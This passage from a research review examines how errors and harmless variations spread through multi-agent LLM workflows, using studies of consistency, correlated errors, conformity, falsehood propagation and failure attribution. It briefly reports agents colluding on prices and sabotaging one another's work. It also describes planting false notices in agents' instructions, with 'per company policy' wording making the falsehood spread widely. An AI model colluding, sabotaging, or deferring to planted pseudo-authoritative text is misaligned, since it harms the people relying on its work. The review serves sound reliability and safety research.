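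Agents also vary more in some parts of their work than in others. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools gave identical replies to identical requests, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order in which agents used the tools and 0.69 for the details they gave them, such as search terms and dates. Final messages matched exactly in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. In a related finding, Rabanser and colleagues reported that agents repeated the same kinds of action more reliably than the order of those actions.

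Yagubyan calls the variation in details benign because it had no significant link with success. Settings with a stable order of tools had a success rate of 90.2 per cent, against 61.2 per cent for the others. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since a run had to use the required tools to count as correct. But "benign" here means harmless to the agent's own task. The shortened name "Tarn Fixings" was also benign in this sense, and it did harm only when another agent used it to search for an order. Yagubyan's tasks had no second agent to mislead.

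Details varied more between runs when the task was vague. Similarity fell from 0.72 on clearly specified tasks to 0.52 on vague ones, such as helping to prepare for tomorrow's meetings. Agents therefore vary more under recognisable conditions, which gives some support to Hollnagel's view that variability is regular enough to anticipate. An analyst could predict which requests will produce a wide spread, but not which details a particular run will contain.

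The best evidence on timing comes from studies of cost, since longer runs use more text. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), the typical spread between repeated coding runs was a factor of 1.34. If a typical run costs $1.00, about two-thirds of runs would then cost between $0.75 and $1.34. More expensive settings varied more in dollars, and rewording the task did not reduce the spread. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive run of a problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and that agents in expensive runs tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly. Such differences in timing matter only where another activity depends on timing at the same scale. In the invoice examples, the critical delays lasted days and came from payment schedules and office staff.

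An agent's variation also has to affect the next agent. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each instruction and found that many models were sensitive to the wording, even though most coped well with technical faults such as a failed tool. One agent's wording could therefore change another's result, as the confident match report did in the invoice case. However, the test paraphrased a user's instructions, not another agent's output.

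### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Repeated runs also make it possible to separate errors that an agent makes every time from errors that come and go. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard decomposition from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error. On a multiple-choice question, a model with high bias keeps choosing the same wrong option, while a model with high variance switches between options. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and calculated the share of error due to variance.

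That share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the question does not fully explain the rise. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They mean unpredictable errors by one model, whereas Hollnagel's claim is that acceptable variations combine. The models they tested are several generations old.

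The two kinds of error need different remedies, because averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. Suppose an agent's error is 0.10, of which bias² contributes 0.04 and variance 0.06. Averaging four independent answers divides the variance by four, which reduces the error to 0.04 + 0.015 = 0.055. More answers cannot reduce it below 0.04. In an experiment with o4-mini on science questions, the variance likewise fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is also impractical for many actions, such as payments, because an agent cannot repeat them and average the results.

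A consistent bias also makes agents' deviations more likely to coincide when a workflow uses several copies of one model, because the copies share the bias. Random sampling doesn't have this effect, because each agent samples separately.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. It covered 71 models and used questions with three wrong options each. Random choice among the wrong options would produce agreement one-third of the time, but the models agreed about 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option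 87 per cent of the time.

A second measure is the correlation between errors, which runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 when two models with equal error rates always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how it determines the value of a second opinion. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

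p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose one agent accepts 10 per cent of false invoices and a second accepts 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, 0.5 per cent of false invoices get past both (0.1 × 0.05). Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 across the text answers of 15 models. If the two agents' errors were correlated to that degree, the share would rise by 1.6 points to about 2.1 per cent, more than four times as many as with independent errors. If the first agent accepted every false invoice that the second accepted, 5 per cent would get through, and the first agent would add no protection.

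Using models from different families helped little. In tests that read the models' judgements from their internal activity rather than their answers, the correlation was 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim barely changed. With one way of reading the activity, it was 9.8 per cent within a family and 8.9 per cent across families; with another, it was 8.4 and 8.9 per cent. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation, so a company may gain more from a more accurate checker than from one in a different family.

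Adding more checkers has quickly diminishing returns for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent.

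This is good evidence for common-cause failures, including the monoculture collapse that Reid and colleagues warn about. It is only indirect evidence for resonance failures, because the studies counted wrong answers and did not measure the correlation between acceptable deviations. That correlation greatly raised the risk in the constructed invoice example.

### Agents that see one another's answers

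Agents can also come to agree by reading one another's output. Experiments on this often copy a 1951 study by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong group on about 32 per cent of the critical trials. In the version in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model answers a multiple-choice question after reading the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option.

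Models do yield to such majorities, and *Silent Dissent* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that they yield more when they are uncertain. The paper also examined the internal activity of agents that had yielded and found that they still represented their original premise. In a workflow, that information would be lost at the hand-off, because the next agent receives only the stated answer.

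Discussion can therefore make a group of copies less accurate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model did better when each revised its own answer alone than when they debated without guidance. It attributes the worse results of debate to conformity, to the models' fragility when their context changes, and to failures in how the group reaches a consensus. But a model may also change its answer simply because it is asked again, so *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) adds a control in which the model answers a second time without seeing its peers' answers. Experiments without such a control probably exaggerate the group's influence.

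### Harmless habits in groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the most direct tests of how individual habits combine. When groups of Claude agents worked together, agents with similar models, instructions and software often made the same choice even when they had many options. The paper calls such agents "low variance". Agents can word their messages differently and still make the same decision, so this finding does not contradict the repeated-run studies.

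In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate working copy of the code, named "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random would have chosen the same name at least 35 per cent of the time (18/30 × 17/29). The name is a nuisance only because so many agents chose it. In another experiment, each agent in a group had to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

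The most damaging coincidence involved a shared queue for computing jobs. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A single program making 30 requests a second would have needed about 22 hours to send that many. Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner but both lose if both do it. They settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which reduced everyone's reward.

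Anthropic also varied the group size, having 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but few entered the final code, often because they conflicted. The share of changes accepted fell steeply as the group grew. Since the model stayed the same, this is good evidence that interaction among the agents caused much of the trouble. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by working mostly in their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and had most of their changes accepted.

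A decision task gave the clearest comparison between individuals and groups. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts that the others did not, and these together favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Across 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 per cent. The models could evidently judge the facts, so the groups lost accuracy in sharing and weighing them.

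Telling every agent to trust its peers more would be a risky remedy, because it would help a group with hidden facts but harm an agent with a dishonest source. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. The right amount of trust depends on the other agents, just as the right limit on a supplier's name depended on how the next agent searched.

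Anthropic also reports that agents colluded on prices and sabotaged one another's work. These are conflicts of goals rather than harmless habits, because the agents were told to maximise their own profit or to complete incompatible tasks.

None of the experiments fully meets the definition of a resonance failure. Anthropic does not report limits set in advance, so 30 requests a second may have been excessive from the start, which would make the flooded queue a common-cause failure. Most of the agents worked side by side as near-identical peers, whereas the invoice agents have different jobs and pass work along a chain. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models. The experiments show that harmless habits can combine badly in a test, but they cannot show that ordinary variations combine to cause accidents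 in real workflows.

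## Experiments on errors passed between agents

In a chain such as the invoice workflow, a deviation in one agent's output causes harm only if later agents let it through. Each later agent may amplify the deviation, pass it on unchanged or reduce it. Experiments on this give conflicting results. In some, nearly every agent ends up repeating a single false statement, while in others each agent removes some of its predecessor's mistakes.

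### A false notice in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked one falsehood through workflows built with six popular agent frameworks. The falsehood was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, which they put in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as adopting the notice if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the output rejected it.

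| Arrangement | Frameworks | How the notice spread | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | LangChain, MetaGPT | One agent after another | 89.2%, 100% |
| Star, with a central agent and several workers | LangGraph, CrewAI | To all the workers at once, after the central agent adopted it | 100%, 100% |
| Mesh, in which all agents read all messages | AutoGen, CAMEL | To everyone within about three messages | 100%, 100% |

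Some of the workflows included a reviewer, but it did not reliably stop the notice from spreading. Where an error started had more effect on how far it spread. In the two star frameworks, a falsehood planted in the central agent reached every agent. The central agent damped errors from the workers, so a falsehood planted in a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of agents in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI.

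Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the falsehood in round t, then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + [1 − sᵢ(t)] × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

Here β is the chance that one message from an agent that holds the falsehood passes it on, δ is the chance that an agent drops the falsehood, and the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. In the mesh, the fitted β was 0.37. An agent that reads a message from one misinformed agent therefore has a 37 per cent chance of adopting the falsehood. With two misinformed agents, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63² = 60 per cent.

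From this model, Xie and colleagues derive a warning rule that a small error should grow if βρ > δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which agents read which. In a mesh of five agents ρ is 4, so βρ is 1.48, far above the fitted δ of 0.025. In a one-way chain ρ is zero because no message ever returns to an earlier agent. The rule therefore predicts no growth for any value of β, but the notice reached at least 89 per cent of agents in both chain frameworks, because an error can travel down a short chain without feedback. A developer who applied the rule to the invoice agents would get false reassurance. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor.

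The model's close fit to the observed curves is also weaker evidence than it looks. For the main fit, the agents passed on a meaningless random codeword, so the test measured copying rather than belief. Each curve had four points, and the model had two adjustable parameters. When fitted to logs of real attacks, the model had a typical error of about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A second experiment shows how much the near-total spread depended on the way the falsehood entered. This time Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead of an instruction. In most combinations of framework and task, it reached the final product in few runs or none. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step calculations, at 46.7 per cent. When they wrapped the claim in phrases such as "per company policy", it reached the final product in at least 85 per cent of runs in every framework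 except CrewAI. (How far deliberate attacks spread is a different question, which Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) study in *HARP*.)

The agents evidently did not believe everything they read, but they gave great weight to apparent authority. An ordinary output can also seem somewhat authoritative, as the confidently worded match report did in the invoice case.

### Information lost along a chain

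*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) reports that consistency falls steadily as work passes through more agents. The last column of the table shows what consistency would be if each hop after the first lost 12.6 per cent of what remained.

| Hops | Reported consistency | Expected with a constant loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 87% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 76% |
| 5 | 51.8% | 58% |
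| 10 | 23.5% | 30% |

The reported figures fall slightly faster than a constant loss per hop would imply, but the loss is roughly steady after the second hop. It averages about 15 per cent per hop between two and three hops, 16 per cent between three and five, and 15 per cent between five and ten. Repeated loss at a constant rate therefore explains most of the decline.

The hop figures do not support Liu's stronger conclusion that disorder in agent systems grows exponentially. Inconsistency roughly doubles from 12.6 per cent at two hops to 25.9 per cent at three. At that rate, it would have passed 100 per cent by the fifth hop, but the reported figure is 48.2 per cent.

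Liu's paper is also weaker evidence than the other experiments. Liu is the sole author, works for a Shanghai technology company and presents the company's own protocols as the remedy, giving them a perfect score for preserving information. Liu describes four suites of tests but does not say that any of them varied the number of hops, so it is unclear where the figures came from.

Liu states the idea behind resonance failures unusually directly: each deviation is too small to trigger a check, and a failure becomes visible only when enough deviations add up. Liu offers this as a pattern behind observed failures but does not test it.

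### Agents that correct one another

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found the opposite trend without planting any errors. In each of 500 cascades, two or three language models took turns writing and revising an answer about one of ten subjects, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. The researchers split each answer into single claims, compared them with reference facts, and used a language model as a second judge. They combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where higher means more unsupported content.

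In the three-agent cascades, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, and answer quality also fell slightly.

Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. This order can be inferred from the published averages, because LLaMA produced one answer for each three-agent cascade and its average score equals the third agent's. A drop in score between the first and third agents could therefore simply mean that LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3.

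A further test ran the three models in all six possible orders, which helps to separate the two effects. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with an average of 0.418 when it wrote first. The model therefore did 0.08 to 0.09 better when it had other agents' answers to revise, a little more than half of the drop in the main experiment. This part of the improvement came with almost no loss of accuracy, which stayed at about 0.79.

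Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked what happened to individual claims at each hand-off:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error survived | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a sound claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

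Deleting information lowers a hallucination score but can be harmful in a workflow. In the invoice case, the word "(Northern)" was deleted, and a score that counts only unsupported claims would not have penalised that.

Correction was also easier in this experiment than it would be for the invoice agents. Each model read the original question and all the earlier answers, so it could work out its own answer and compare it with the others. The risk agent in the invoice workflow reads only the match report, so it cannot restore a word that the reading agent dropped two steps earlier.

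Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for both directions in one model. They point out that a receiving agent may adopt a wrong answer, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. The model estimates the receiver's log-odds of error, a form of probability in which zero means 50 per cent, as

L = b + (1 − r)c + rw.

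In this formula, b reflects evidence about the receiver alone and r is the estimated probability that the sender is wrong. The exchange contributes c if the sender is right and w if the sender is wrong. Suppose that b is −1, c is −0.5 and r is 0.8. If the receiver appears to have copied the sender, w might be 2, which makes the receiver's risk 62 per cent. The risk falls to 13 per cent if w is −1, as it might be when the receiver appears to have caught the mistake. The epidemic model cannot represent this second case, because in that model a misinformed neighbour can only raise an agent's chance of adopting the falsehood.

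Ganguly and colleagues tested the formula on errors that arose naturally when small Qwen3 models answered questions in groups of four. They measured how often a wrong final answer received a higher risk estimate than a right one, which would happen half the time by chance. Including the exchange between agents in the estimate raised this rate by about 5 percentage points on average. On medical questions, the estimates for the smallest models were still close to chance. The method needs the receiver's finished output, so it can flag a doubtful result for review but cannot predict one before the run.

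### How the conflicting results fit together

| Study | What entered the workflow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, first experiment | A false notice in an agent's instructions | 89 to 100% of agents adopted it |
| Xie and colleagues, second experiment | A false claim in an ordinary message | It rarely reached the final product |
| Liu | Ordinary work, with no planted error | Consistency fell to 23.5% after ten hops |
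| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models' own unsupported claims | The hallucination score fell by about a third over three agents |

These results are compatible if whether a deviation persists depends on what the next agent can check. An agent that has the original question can spot a bad answer, while one that finds a false notice in its own instructions has little reason to doubt it. The studies also used different measures. An agent that shortens a text may remove both false claims and useful details, which would count as damping on a hallucination score but as loss on a measure of preserved information. None of these studies varied only the agent's access to the original source, so the explanation about checking is plausible but untested.

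For a FRAM analyst, this means that the same model could damp a deviation in one workflow and pass it on in another.

### Predicting spread from local measurements

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict the effect of an error on a whole workflow from measurements of each agent. Their model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), involves four steps:

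1. Run the workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error.
2. At each agent, use a language model as a judge to score how far the input and the output differ between the two runs. The scores cover factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.
3. From many such pairs, estimate how upstream changes alter each agent's input, and how a change in its input alters its output.
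4. Multiply these effects along each path through the workflow, and add up the paths that lead to the final output.

If there is only one kind of error, each agent's response is a single number. In a chain of three agents with responses of 0.8, 1.5 and 0.5, a planted change of 0.4 leads to a final change of 0.4 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.24. The first and third agents damp the change, and the second amplifies it. REPA uses a table of numbers for each agent because one kind of error can cause another. For example, a factual error in the input can lead to an irrelevant output.

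Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six arrangements: a chain, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. The agents ran on three Qwen models and answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Across the three models, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.84. A direct regression from the planted error to the final output, which ignored the agents in between, had a correlation of 0.47. Knowing how each agent responds and how the agents connect therefore helps predict which conditions are most vulnerable.

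REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on scales from 0 to 1, only slightly below the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten sets of questions, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. REPA is therefore better suited to deciding where to look first than to estimating how much damage an error will do.

A related calculation can help choose which agent to repair. Yu and colleagues disabled agents in the six workflows, which reduced accuracy to 0.17, and then restored the instructions of at most one agent. They chose the agent whose work had deteriorated most after accounting for problems inherited from upstream. This raised accuracy to 0.31, close to the 0.32 of the workflow with no agents disabled. Choosing the agent with the largest visible change worked less well, because that agent may only be passing on another agent's problem.

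FRAM analysts usually rely on judgement to rate whether each coupling in a diagram is damping or amplifying. They could base these labels on REPA's measured responses instead, but they could not use REPA unchanged to find resonance failures.

First, REPA assumes that effects add up in proportion. In the Tarn Fixings case, removing any one of the four variations would have prevented the wrong payment. A model that only adds might assign a quarter of the harm to each variation and so predict that removing one would leave three-quarters of the harm, when it would actually have left none. The payment depended partly on a threshold, the risk score at which the clerk steps in.

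The second reason is that REPA starts from a planted difference. Without one, it predicts no effect, however much the agents vary from run to run.

### Architectures and checking steps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. When agents worked independently and a final step only combined their results, errors in the traces were 17.2 times as high as for a single agent. When a central agent checked the results first, they were 4.4 times as high.

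The independent agents did not read one another's messages, so the factor of 17.2 does not mean that errors grew from one agent to the next. Nobody removed them before the final answer. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains the benefit of a central check with a simple model in which n agents handle separate parts of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. The probability of failure is then

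1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If five agents each complete one part of a task with an error rate of 10 per cent, the probability that at least one part is wrong is 41 per cent. If a central agent catches three-quarters of the errors, the error rate for each part falls to 2.5 per cent and the probability of failure to 12 per cent. This model explains why checking helps, but it can't explain the full factor of 17.2 for a small team, because n agents fail at most n times as often as a single agent. It also assumes independent errors, although different language models often make the same mistakes.

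Checking did not make teams better at every task. Compared with a single agent, teams' performance ranged from 80.8 per cent better on financial analysis with central coordination to 70 per cent worse on planning tasks with independent agents. Every multi-agent arrangement did at least 39 per cent worse on those planning tasks, in which each step limits the next. Kim and colleagues attribute this to coordination, which used part of a fixed amount of computation and left less for reasoning. Splitting a task whose steps depend closely on each other may therefore create more problems than checking removes.

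A shared source of error weakens checking further. When Yu and colleagues planted the same error in the material that all agents received, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with only 2 to 4 points when they planted it in one agent's input. The drop also depended on how the agents were arranged. With one model, an error in the shared material lowered accuracy from 0.38 to 0.08 in the mesh, but only from 0.34 to 0.28 in the feedback loop.

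More discussion among agents does not reliably correct errors. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) reports that debate does not consistently beat a simple vote. *Position* (2026), an essay on how agents influence one another, argues that more capable models worsen the problem because their persuasive explanations encourage others to defer. It reports that groups of large models reached near-total agreement with almost no correction, while small models stayed more independent. This may not hold for the newest models, since Mythos 5 coped well with a lying source in Anthropic's route-choosing test.

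Xie and colleagues tested a more formal check, using software that intercepts every message, splits it into single claims and compares these with a record of confirmed claims. It sends contradicted claims back to the agent for correction. Depending on the setting, it either verifies uncertain claims or passes them on with a warning.

| Safeguard | Final product free of the planted claim | Usable and free of the claim | Text used per safe result, in tokens |
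|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim checking, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checking, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

AGrail, an existing safeguard, kept the falsehood out of most final products, but often did so by stopping the work. The claim-checking software had to block false claims to be effective. When it only detected them, it protected 3.1 per cent of runs, compared with 2.2 per cent with no safeguard.

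Claim checking would help against resonance failures only if a message contained a claim the checker could recognise as wrong. "The supplier is Tarn Fixings" would pass, because the naming rule allows the short form. A strict checker might have stopped "the supplier is on file", but only if it could see the full name on the original invoice. Otherwise, it would have compared one shortened name with another.

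### Testing combinations of acceptable outputs

Most experiments on how errors spread between agents start with a planted falsehood, so they test fault cascades. Jamshidi et al. and Ganguly et al. let errors arise naturally, but they still track wrong claims and answers. None of these studies set limits for each agent in advance and then tested whether outputs within those limits could together cause harm.

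*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* describes earlier work in which researchers planted correct and incorrect outputs and measured how each changed the final decision. The same technique would test for resonance failures if researchers planted only acceptable outputs and varied only their combination.

In the invoice workflow, a tester could write down the limits first and then vary four conditions, each with two permitted values:

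| Condition | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name in the invoice record | Full | Short |
| Similar supplier's open order | Far from the invoice amount | Within 2 per cent of it |
| Small difference in amount, if there is one | The match report mentions it | The match report leaves it out |
| New supplier added to the file | Before the invoice arrives | On the third working day |

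The tester would run each of the 16 combinations of the four conditions 1,000 times. To keep the names and report wording realistic, the tester would take them from the agents' earlier outputs. The agents would otherwise work freely. If any output crossed its limit, the tester would count that run separately as a possible component failure.

Suppose wrong payments occur in 0.1 per cent of runs when every condition has its first value, and changing any one condition adds 0.2 percentage points. If the effects add up, changing all four conditions should produce wrong payments in 0.9 per cent of runs, or about nine in 1,000. If 150 in 1,000 runs produced wrong payments while every output stayed inside its limit, that would be strong evidence of a resonance failure. A result close to nine would be evidence against one in this workflow.

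Such a result would show that the combination is dangerous, but not how common it is. To find out, the tester would let the workflow run without interference and count how often the second values coincide. If each appeared independently in 10 per cent of invoices, all four would coincide in one invoice in 10,000. A shared language model or a busy purchasing office could make them coincide more often.

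Testing FRAM itself would require a larger workflow, with so many combinations that the dangerous ones would be hard to guess. Three teams would receive the same description of the workflow and the same access to staff. One would use FRAM, another fault trees and the third no formal method. Before any runs, each team would list the combinations it considered most dangerous. If 20 out of 1,000 combinations were harmful and each team could name 50, a random list would contain one harmful combination on average. To justify the extra work, the FRAM team's list would have to contain clearly more than that, and more than either of the other teams' lists.

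## Studies of recorded runs and the search for the decisive error

If agent workflows fail because one part breaks, the trace of a failed run should show which agent broke and at which step. Researchers have looked for such faults in well over a thousand recorded runs. They can usually describe what went wrong, and models now often identify the agent that human experts blamed. Finding the exact step is much harder, and experts who read the same trace often choose different steps.

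### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces of seven popular agent frameworks working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts first read 150 traces from five of the frameworks, averaging more than 15,000 lines per trace. They grouped the problems as they found them, without a prepared list of faults. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups.

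| Group | Failure modes and their shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) | 32.4% |
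| Task verification | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

The shares add up to 100 per cent, so each is a percentage of the recorded failures, not of the runs. They are also dated, because most of the runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the same reason, the frameworks' failure rates, which ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent of tasks, are no guide to current models.

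To test the definitions, three annotators labelled 15 traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after discussing their disagreements. In the final rounds, their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the whole collection. In a comparison with the experts, it found 77 per cent of the failures they had marked.

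The high agreement shows that trained readers can recognise the same kinds of trouble, but they might still disagree on the cause, because a trace can have several MAST labels and none of them marks the decisive error. In one trace, an agent in charge of a phone service did not tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues classify this as withholding information, but a question from the supervisor would also have prevented the failure.

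Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how a system is organised. When both frameworks used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60 to 68 per cent fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Adding a check of the overall objective to ChatDev raised its success rate by 15.6 per cent without changing the model. These results are evidence against blaming every failure on the model. They do not favour resonance over component failure, however, because a missing check is a defect that an investigator can locate.

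### The same taxonomy on newer models

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. They counted the distinct failure modes in each failed run. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares failed and successful runs of the same three models and finds that incorrect verification best distinguishes the failed runs from the successful ones.

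| Model | Failure modes per failed run | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.6 | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.7 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.3 | 94% | 50% |

Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained an incorrect check, and more than 90 per cent of Kimi-K2's successful runs repeated steps. Whether such a flaw does harm must depend on what else happens in the run, as a FRAM analyst would expect. However, an incorrect check is outside any sensible limit for ordinary variability, and Sebin and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B's failures as cascades that start from a small mismatch between reasoning and action. The traces also come from a single agent with tools, so they contain no hand-offs between agents.

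The share of each failure type in MAST may not carry over to workflows whose agents keep separate records, because the agents that Cemri and colleagues studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) offers a taxonomy for agents that each hold their own context. Step repetition, the most common failure in MAST, has no counterpart in this taxonomy because it presupposes a shared process. The taxonomy also includes failures missing from MAST, such as "wording-driven discovery" and "undiscovered capability". The invoice agents see only what earlier agents pass on, so they resemble the systems this taxonomy covers more than the ones in MAST.

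### Naming the agent and the step

A MAST label identifies the kind of failure but not where in the run it occurred. In automated failure attribution, a language model reads the trace of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task and introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When, which contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

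The definition imagines a repair. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Someone replaces the action of one agent at step t with a correct action, leaves everything before it unchanged and adjusts what follows. Step t is a decisive error if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(repaired run) = 0.

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest becomes the label. Agent accuracy is the share of failures for which a model names the agent that made the decisive error. Step accuracy is the share for which it names the exact step. If a model names the right agent but the wrong one of that agent's ten messages, the answer counts toward agent accuracy but not step accuracy.

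In the first tests, the best agent accuracy was 53.5 per cent and the best step accuracy was 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. A few months later, *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported a step accuracy of up to 36.2 per cent with a method based on causal inference.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for more recent models on the same benchmark. The benchmark's short traces average nine steps and come from teams of agents that a program assembled for each question. The long traces average 29 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system.

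| Model | Agent accuracy, short traces | Step accuracy, short traces | Agent accuracy, long traces | Step accuracy, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

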